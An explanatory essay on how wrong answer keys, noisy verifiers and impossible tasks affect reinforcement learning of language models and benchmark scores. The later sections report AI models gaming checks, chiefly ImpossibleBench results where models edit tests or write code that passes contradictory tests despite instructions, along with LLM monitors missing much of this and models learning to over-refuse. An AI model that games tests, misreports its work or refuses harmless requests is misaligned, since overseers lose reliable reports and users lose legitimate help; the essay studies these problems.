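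Selecting problems that the model fails will not find a wrong answer key that matches the model's usual mistake, because the problem looks easy. If such a problem stays in training and seven of eight attempts match the key, MaxRL gives it little weight, but GRPO upweights pass rates near 1 as well as low ones. The one correct attempt is marked wrong and gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO, compared with −1 under MaxRL, so GRPO strongly discourages the attempt that the model should learn from.

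*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key *active* if the model can produce the matching answer and *inactive* if it can't. An inactive key mainly wastes attempts, while an active one rewards wrong answers. A key can change from one to the other as the model learns.

### The Big-Math calculation

The effect of GRPO's weighting depends on how many problems have extreme pass rates. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. The share of the gradient from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% under Dr. GRPO to 17.5% under GRPO.

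These figures overstate the extra weight on hard problems in ordinary training, because the extreme problems include very easy ones and the calculation assumes a very large number of attempts. In a simulation with eight attempts per problem, the share of the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many of their groups were silent. At that group size, about 44% of all Big-Math groups would be silent.

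Llama-3.1-8B never solved about 8,600 of the problems (4.0%). These problems may have wrong keys or be too hard, but either way they don't affect training as long as no attempt matches the key.

The simulation also showed how a modest difference in weights can add up. It started 6,000 artificial problems at pass rates drawn from Big-Math and gave each its own adjustable score, so progress on one could not help another. After 150 steps, the average pass rate of the initially hardest quarter was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was faster than both but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation treated every success as genuine, but the methods use only the marks, so they would reinforce a wrong answer equally well if it matched the answer key.

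### The case for training on hard problems

This pressure is useful when the problems are sound. Pikus and colleagues found that training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K raised accuracy more than training on the easiest tenth, and 8 to 15 percentage points more than training on a tenth of medium difficulty. The models trained on the hardest problems were already ahead after 300 of the 1,000 training steps. Across models and subsets, the share of steps with mixed results explained about two-thirds of the variation in improvement, which supports the view that hard problems help because they keep providing a training signal.

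The number of problems does not explain the result either. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 84% accuracy when Pikus and colleagues trained it on the 409 problems it had usually failed, and 68% when they trained it on an equally large sample of the GSM8K problems it had solved more often.

The advantage was smaller for a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 40.3 points from training on the hardest tenth and 36.5 from the easiest, probably because it could still learn from the easiest problems. There is also little evidence that hard training problems help on harder tests. On a 15-problem set from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model solved five problems before training and six after training on the hardest tenth, with eight attempts at each problem.

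Pikus and colleagues report no check for wrong answer keys, so their hardest subsets may have contained some. Selecting problems the model often failed still worked, possibly in part because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If the model never matched a wrong key, that key would not have taught it a wrong answer.

The results for MaxRL support a steeper weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared it with GRPO and with RLOO, which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor, on a million computer-generated mazes. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO with 128, and MaxRL with only 4 beat RLOO with 128. On GSM8K, a small model trained with GRPO or RLOO reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook both after about 30 passes.

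The researchers also trained two larger models on roughly 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four tests in the main comparison. GRPO often made the models less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while MaxRL raised that likelihood above the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons. Models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as those trained with MaxRL to find a correct answer by repeated sampling.

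Those last figures assume that a perfect verifier picks out the correct answer when the model is in use. This is realistic for a formal proof, which a program can check, but not for a question whose answer nobody knows. Even with such a verifier, the training keys may have contained errors. The results show that 1/p can be a good weight on these datasets, but not how many wrong keys would cancel the gains.

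### Hard problems that stay unlearnable

A correct attempt does not guarantee that a model will learn from a hard problem. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct attempt during training but had a pass rate below 10% at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they counted only problems that met this definition in all three training runs.

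Between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% were unlearnable, slightly more than the 26% it reliably learned.

A shortage of successes does not seem to fully explain the gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems. When Chen and colleagues gave every problem exactly one successful and seven failed attempts per group, reusing earlier successes where necessary, performance on the learnable problems improved more slowly, but the gap remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 attempts each did not close it, nor did supervised training on correct solutions. Chen and colleagues did not test MaxRL, but these results give little reason to expect that weighting rare successes more heavily would be enough.

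Successful attempts on unlearnable problems often contained bad reasoning. In one example, the model was asked for the volume of a region in space. It mistook the region for a square, multiplied the square's area by an irrelevant factor of one-eighth and arrived at 32, the correct answer. A large advantage would reinforce this faulty reasoning, even though the attempt isn't a false positive, since its answer is right.

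The updates from these attempts also had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on those problems did not carry over. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent these problems poorly, and they found some evidence that more training before reinforcement learning can help.

Wrong keys could produce a similar pattern. If a model occasionally matches a wrong key by mistake, few attempts at the problem are rewarded, the reasoning in those attempts is poor, and the problem has little connection to the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking the keys, so their unlearnable group could include some faulty problems. They also found that, with continued training, the reward on some unlearnable problems eventually rose sharply while accuracy on separate validation problems fell. That would be consistent with memorising either correct answers or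 wrong keys. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is about to learn a problem with a low pass rate and a few successes.

### The dispute over wrong keys

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model trained entirely on wrong keys came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct keys on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Such results suggested that developers could spend less on checking their data.

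Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Shao's team had made these keys from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that did not match the recorded ones. But some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise the recorded answer in a different form. In a first sample of 20 of these keys, Zhu and Kang found that eight were right.

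They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and another model to judge whether the supposedly wrong key matched any of them. They removed the 16.4% of problems whose key matched, which left 12,769. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, so a few of the removed keys could have been wrong, but this would only make the dataset smaller. The researchers manually checked 100 of the judge's final decisions and found no mistakes.

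Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy after training on the remaining wrong keys was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5% lower on AMC competition problems than after training on correct keys. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of wrong keys came from learning the expected format.

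The damage grew with the share of wrong keys. Zhu and Kang report an average loss of 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8% when all of them were. The 1.5% figure is more relevant to a dataset with occasional errors, and it is much less dramatic than the paper's title suggests.

Because the wrong keys came from the model's own answers, this experiment mostly tests mistakes that look easy. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. Zhu and Kang's explanation is that training rewarded the model for answers it already favoured and so reduced its exploration of alternatives. The experiment provides little evidence about rare false positives, where difficulty weighting has its largest effect.

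### Why random keys can still do damage

Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as answer keys, and the model's accuracy fell to between 6.7% and 27.8% below that of the untrained model. If random keys were harmless whenever they produced no training signal, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

A possible explanation is that random numbers used as answer keys usually produce no training signal, but an attempt occasionally matches one by chance. If only one of the 16 attempts at a problem matches, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 under GRPO. Because every key was random, few correct rewards counteracted these matches, and lucky guesses supplied almost all of the signal. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation, and other instabilities in training may have contributed.

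Yang and colleagues used strings that the model was unlikely to output as inactive keys, so these keys came closer to never rewarding an answer. To create active keys, they replaced correct keys during training with wrong answers that the model had just produced. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error. The table gives its average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8 before training.

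| Wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive keys, only 80 problems had correct keys, yet the model improved by more than 11 points. Even when few keys are correct, they can therefore produce much of the benefit of training, which makes Zhu and Kang's explanation of the earlier results more plausible. With 90% active keys, the model performed worse after training than before.

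When 30% to 70% of the keys were wrong, the two kinds of error had similar effects on the mathematics tests. The difference was clearer on three tests of other kinds of knowledge and reasoning, where the average score with half of the keys wrong was 57.2 for inactive keys and 49.1 for active ones. The training sets were small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results support the view that wrong keys do more harm when they match answers the model can produce.

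Keeping only the items with the lowest loss, a common remedy for wrong labels in supervised learning, lowered the mathematics average from 35.5 to 18.1 with 50% active keys. Yang and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning a low loss often means that the model's attempts at a problem all succeeded or all failed, so the rule selected problems from which the model could learn little.

### Random mistakes and fixed wrong keys

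Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about noise. In their model, the verifier makes random mistakes on individual attempts. Let TPR be the fraction of correct attempts that it marks correct and FPR the fraction of wrong attempts that it marks correct. The direction of learning depends on the difference:

J = TPR − FPR.

The model improves if J is positive, because correct attempts then get more reward on average than wrong ones, and gets worse if J is negative. For example, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. According to Rad and colleagues, training with this verifier would take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect one but eventually reach the same accuracy.

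The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial mistakes to the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of learning than for the claim that final accuracy would be the same.

A wrong key rejects the correct answer on every attempt, rather than at random, so TPR is zero for that problem. If no wrong attempt matches the key, FPR and J are also zero, and training on that problem has no effect. If some do match, J is negative, and training on that problem makes the model worse. A dataset with 10% wrong keys could have an average J of nearly 0.9, and training on it could still teach the model wrong answers to some problems. Rad and colleagues can therefore be right about random mistakes,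 and Zhu and Kang about wrong keys.

Learning from problems with correct keys can partly counteract the damage from wrong keys. When Yang and colleagues made half of the keys wrong, the model's most common answers at first became more accurate on both groups of problems. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Yang and colleagues prove that skills learned from the correctly keyed problems can cause the early improvement, assuming that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong key. This assumption is least likely to hold on hard problems, where a wrong answer may have the higher probability from the start.

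### Corrections that assume random mistakes

Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to correct rewards when the verifier's error rates are known. The backward correction adjusts the reward itself. In its standard form, it replaces the reward r with

(r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Correcting for these errors changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Correct attempts then get an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and wrong attempts get an average of zero, as they would with a perfect verifier.

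The averages are right only if the mistakes are random. On a problem with a wrong key, every correct attempt gets −0.14 and every attempt that matches the key gets 1.29. The correction increases the gap in favour of the wrong answer from 1 to 1.43.

Zhu and Kang tested the other version, the forward correction, which adjusts the policy gradient. They gave it the true noise rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. With half of the mathematics keys wrong, it did not reliably improve on ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the same assumption that errors occur at random, because the errors in their keys depended on the problem.

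### Real errors in BIRD

Artificial errors may differ from those that people make, so Zhu and Kang also examined BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 training items, and another checked the corrections. They found errors in 372, or 62%.

They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the original versions were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. The test questions came from a separately corrected version of BIRD, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the difference.

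The forward correction did not solve the problem here either. Models trained with it on the original items were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones, and one model did clearly worse with it than with ordinary GRPO. This is stronger evidence for checking data than the experiments with entirely wrong keys, because the errors were real and the result held across several large models. But an error rate of 62% is unusually high, and a few percent of wrong keys would probably reduce accuracy much less.

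### Comparing the weights on wrong keys

None of these results shows directly whether difficulty weighting makes wrong keys more harmful. Zhu and Kang came close to testing this when they trained models with GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and three other methods on mathematics problems with 50% wrong keys. No method beat GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all the alternatives were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained with correct keys.

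The comparison is only weak evidence that the choice between these weight functions matters little when half of the keys are wrong, because Zhu and Kang ran only GRPO on correct keys. If Dr. GRPO would have been less accurate than GRPO on correct keys, the same score on noisy data would mean that the errors reduced its accuracy less. The wrong keys were also the model's own earlier answers, which usually look easy, so there were few rare false positives for difficulty weighting to amplify.

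A more direct test would train Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL on the same problems, with correct keys and with wrong keys that the model matches only occasionally. When one attempt in eight matches the key, the three methods give that attempt advantages of 0.875, 2.65 and 7 respectively, which suggests that MaxRL would lose the most accuracy and Dr. GRPO the least. With keys that repeat the model's usual mistake, GRPO might do worse than MaxRL, because GRPO penalises the rare correct attempt more heavily.

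## What impossible tasks do to training

In a fixed dataset, an impossible task mostly wastes attempts, because with GRPO and similar methods the model learns nothing from a problem that every attempt fails. Impossible tasks do more harm when a program searches for tasks that the model fails, because they keep meeting that criterion however much the model learns. They also do more harm when an attempt can pass the check without doing the task, because training then rewards only the attempts that do so.

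### An adversary that walls off the goal

Developers often train navigation agents in computer-generated levels, such as grids with walls and a goal. Random walls seldom form anything like a maze, so some developers train a second program, the adversary, to build levels that the agent fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why this often produces levels with no route to the goal. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's return, which is the total reward the agent collects in a level. At first, the adversary gets the same reward for a long maze as for a sealed room. Its reward for the maze falls when the agent learns to solve it, while its reward for the sealed room stays at the maximum.

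In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, agents trained against this adversary learned to solve mazes no longer than those solved by agents trained on random levels. In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. Once they removed the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

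Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same levels as the agent in training, the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

regret = return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist.

In practice, PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average return. The returns in this table are invented, and reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return.

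| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Adversary's reward for failure | Adversary's reward under PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long maze that neither solves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for the sealed room, and it gets the most for the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist learns the short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones. However, a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents also earns no reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from an impossible one.

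Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the simple adversary and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Regret that practice cannot reduce

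Selecting levels by regret can also keep an agent training on levels where it has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing gives an average return of 0, while an agent that knew the layout would get 1. The regret is therefore 1, and no amount of practice reduces it. The example's ordinary mazes give a return of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret ends up choosing T-mazes every time, even if the agent still can't solve an ordinary maze.

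The T-maze resembles an underspecified programming task whose tests accept only one of several valid programs. Success is possible, but only by luck.

Beukman and colleagues produced the same failure in a game where the agent must choose the one correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct, while others hid it and had ten times the reward at stake. The standard regret method trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, where the agent can only guess with a one-in-64 chance of being right, and its agent then failed on levels that showed the answer. Their method, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret, then excludes levels that the agent can't distinguish from those and repeats the process on the rest. Its agent did as well as the standard method's agent on the hidden levels and chose correctly every time on the others.

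These experiments used games designed to have irreducible regret, which Beukman and colleagues acknowledge has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. The effect was also milder in one of their own tests, where the adversary could blindfold the agent. The standard method trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but the agent still solved many ordinary mazes.

One reason for the milder record is that practical methods only estimate regret, since nobody knows the best possible return on most levels. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task and found a different fault, which was that both often favoured levels the agent had already mastered. They propose scoring a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for mastered and impossible levels and highest at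 p = 0.5. Training on high-scoring levels beat the established methods in four sets of environments.

This score excludes levels that the agent never passes, but not levels that it passes by luck. An agent that guesses in the T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze would get the highest possible score.

### Language models that write each other's tasks

The same incentives arise when one language model writes tasks for another. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a challenger writes instructions to minimise the solver's reward, as the simple maze adversary does. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes how a challenger that plants bugs in software could exploit its reward by scrambling the whole codebase until the solver can't find the bug. The solver would eventually stop learning, and the challenger would still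 receive its best possible reward.

A common remedy is to give the task-writer no reward if every attempt fails. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), many methods give a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but only if some attempts succeed and some fail. With eight attempts, a task with one success gets a reward of 0.875 and a task with none gets zero. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for any mix of successes and failures and 0 otherwise, so the task-writer gets no extra reward for tasks near the limit of what the solver can do.

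Both rules depend on the verifier. If one attempt in eight passes an impossible task through a false positive, the first rule gives a reward of 0.875, the same as for a very hard but sound task.

Solvable tasks can still be poor practice. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a model to write mathematical statements for a solver to prove. Without a second model to judge their quality, the statements drifted toward long, convoluted conclusions, often with many alternatives joined by "or". *CompassPlay* rewards tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems would. It scored an average of 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 higher on mathematics than a method that rewarded difficulty alone, which suggests that tasks with the same success rate can differ in value.

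### Curiosity and random noise

A *curiosity reward*, which rewards an agent for errors in predicting what it will observe next, has a similar weakness. Prediction error tends to be high in unfamiliar places, so the reward encourages exploration. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone, and the agents scored higher than one that acted at random in at least 70% of 48 Atari games.

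If the next observation is random, even a perfect model can't predict it, so the curiosity reward never runs out. The standard example is a television showing noise. Burda and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze with a rewarded goal at the far end. Agents never found the goal without the curiosity reward, but usually learned to reach it every time with one. Adding a television, and an action that changed its channel, slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The researchers built the maze to demonstrate this problem because they had not seen it in the ordinary games.

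*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good solution. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Similarly, a high loss on a labelled item could have any of several causes.

The earliest fix, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The difference shows in the test environment from *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), where half of a grid shows 200 random black-or-white pixels on every visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07. Once the model has learned to predict 0.5, a reward for error still gives about 7.07 on every visit, but a reward for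 improvement gives nothing.

### Passing a test that no honest answer can pass

An impossible task becomes more dangerous if a model can pass its check by cheating. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at any task pass by cheating and the rest are honest. If honest attempts pass half the time, cheating accounts for 2% of all passes. If they pass 5% of the time, cheating accounts for 17%. On an impossible task, every pass comes from cheating. Difficulty weighting makes this worse, because GRPO and MaxRL reinforce rare successes more strongly than common ones.

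*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often existing models cheat on such tasks. It started with 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and used a language model to alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected answer, so that a program that should return 2 passes only if it returns 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different answer for the same input. The prompts told models not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, so any pass counts as cheating.

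The researchers checked the altered repair tasks by running the original solution and an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of these solutions passed. They had no standard solutions for checking the shorter problems.

On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models either changed the tests or wrote code that passed them without following the description. GPT-5's rate was 76% on the one-off repair tasks but only 2.9% on the one-off versions of the shorter problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

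Several changes reduced cheating:

- **Clearer instructions.** On the conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told simply to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Telling it to stop and explain any flawed test reduced the rate to 1%. On the repair tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved those scores and prevented some of the cheating.
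- **A way to stop.** When models could end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Allowing several submissions with feedback had the opposite effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

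Zhong and colleagues also had other language models look for cheating in the transcripts. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex repair tasks. Training that relied on such a monitor to withhold reward would still reward much of the cheating on the repair tasks.

### Whether harder tasks cause more cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. The argument about passes implies that harder tasks should encourage it, but the evidence is mixed.

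*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle with planted loopholes. The researchers varied the difficulty over five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easier code-repair tasks. They suggest that on a complex repair, even a shortcut may require the model to understand much of the code.

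These results are compatible. Making a puzzle harder lowers the chance of honest success and probably leaves the loophole about as easy to use. In ImpossibleBench, honest success is impossible at every difficulty level, so a harder original task can only make cheating more difficult.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a cause of cheating inside the models. They used stories about everyday events, none involving cheating, to identify a pattern of internal activity associated with things going badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger in the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, which is evidence that it contributes to cheating in that model, but reducing it further made the model treat failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success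 but not from honest failure, so it may reflect failure more than an inclination to cheat.

All of these studies observed models after training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty during training. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to write short texts that met up to nine requirements, such as avoiding commas, and secretly rewarded it for using the word "silver", which was unrelated to the task. The table shows how many training steps it took for half of the texts to contain the word.

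| Scoring of the stated task | Score on the stated task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Must meet all nine requirements | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over nine requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

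The model learned the hidden reward fastest when it could make no progress on the stated task, but also learned it quickly when the task was already solved. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the two rewards. If every text in a group gets the same score on the stated task, only the hidden reward distinguishes them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then cancel the size of the hidden reward, so even a tiny one would have the same effect as a large one.

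The two settings with all nine requirements give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they combine the scores. Averaging, which gives partial credit, delayed the hack from step 38 to step 58. This supports the claim that an unreachable task speeds up reward hacking, but not that hacking rises steadily with difficulty. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The experiment is also only an indirect test of cheating on impossible tasks, because the hidden word was a separate source of reward, not a way to pass the stated check.

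In a related experiment with a story-writing prompt, the company rewarded the word "Tuesday", which initially appeared in only 0.16% of the stories. By step 100, it appeared in nearly half. A rare way of earning reward can therefore become common if the model finds it at least occasionally.

### Rewarding "this cannot be done"

Impossible tasks can be useful in training if the developer rewards the model for recognising them. The task then has a correct answer, so an honest attempt can succeed. ImpossibleBench's method would supply suitable examples, because the developer creates the contradictions and so knows which tasks contain one. GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task as impossible, which suggests that some models can already recognise many of these contradictions.

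Rewarding a model for reporting impossible tasks can also teach it to give up on hard ones. Suppose that a pass and a correct report both earn 1, everything else earns 0, and a task has a 10% chance of being impossible. Reporting it as impossible earns 0.1 on average. If the model would pass half the time when the task is sound, attempting it earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, so attempting is better. If it would pass only 5% of the time, attempting earns 0.045, so the model gets more reward by reporting the task as impossible, even though it is probably sound.

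A penalty of 1 for a false report lowers the average reward for reporting to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The model then gains by reporting a hard task only if the task is more likely than not to be impossible. But the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. A shortcut that always passes the tests earns 1 whether or not the task is sound, while a report earns that much on average only if the model is certain the task is impossible. The developer would still need to hide the tests or detect the shortcuts.

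*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle images as well as text. When the rewards for refusing and answering were uneven, models learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests too often. Models could also learn to report that tasks are impossible too often, particularly if the developer marks some solvable tasks as impossible.

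Zhong and colleagues changed the models' instructions and available actions but not their training, so the results don't show whether a model that learned to report impossible tasks would keep doing so or would do so on other tasks. The contradictions in their tasks are also unusually explicit. A model trained on them might learn to notice when a test contradicts the description but still miss a test that requires an unstated detail, which is one of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

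## Flawed items in hard benchmarks

Faulty items distort scores as well as training. A few wrong answer keys hardly matter when models fail most of a new benchmark, but they can determine which model ranks first once the best models pass nearly everything. By then, developers can do little to raise their scores except match the wrong answers.

### Two models with 45 errors each

Suppose that a benchmark has a noise rate of ε. Let s be the share of sound items that a model passes, and m the share of faulty items on which it satisfies the grader anyway. Then

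score = (1 − ε)s + εm.

If a fraction ε of a benchmark's items have faulty answer keys, a model that solves every sound item and matches no faulty key scores 1 − ε. A model can score higher only by matching some of the faulty keys. Two models can also get the same score when one solves more of the sound items and the other matches more of the faulty keys.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the GSM8K test set to make *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025). They examined the 219 of its 1,319 questions on which at least one leading model's answer differed from the key. They removed 110, mostly for ambiguity, corrected the key for 10 and left 99 unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the original test, but Claude made 2 on the cleaned test and Llama made 17.

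About 43 of Claude's errors and 28 of Llama's therefore came from questions that the revision changed or removed. Llama matched the recorded answer on roughly 15 more of these faulty questions than Claude did, which offset its 15 extra errors on the sound ones. The counts don't show whether Llama read the ambiguous questions as their writers did or had seen the answers in training.

### An audit of failures only

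The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, to find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as in the SymPy repair. The other 7 had various faults. One task with overly strict tests asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. These faults remained after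 an earlier review, in which three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept 500.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the others are sound, a model that passes none of the 82 can't score above 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of those (86%) could be faulty. However, some models pass faulty tasks. If the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82, a model that also solved those 31 and scored 80.9% would have at most 51 faulty tasks among its failures (54%).

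OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in the same way, so the audit alone can't establish that faults are more common among failed tasks. If all 362 are sound, selecting o3's failures raised the share of faulty tasks from 16.4% to 59.4%, but if 59.4% of the 362 are faulty too, the selection did not change the share.

The first case is probably closer to the truth for tests that are too strict, because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, which would be unlikely if their tests rejected most correct solutions. But o3 could easily have passed tests that are too lax, since those accept incomplete work. An audit of failures will miss most lax tests, so it can find most of the faults that lower scores and still underestimate the total number of faults in a benchmark.

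### Scores above the ceiling

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered passes as well as failures. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, which gave 249, or 34.1%. The published estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

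This time lax tests did appear. The engineers named them as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. They were also common in a random sample of 100 tasks described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum. One sampled task requires a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address.

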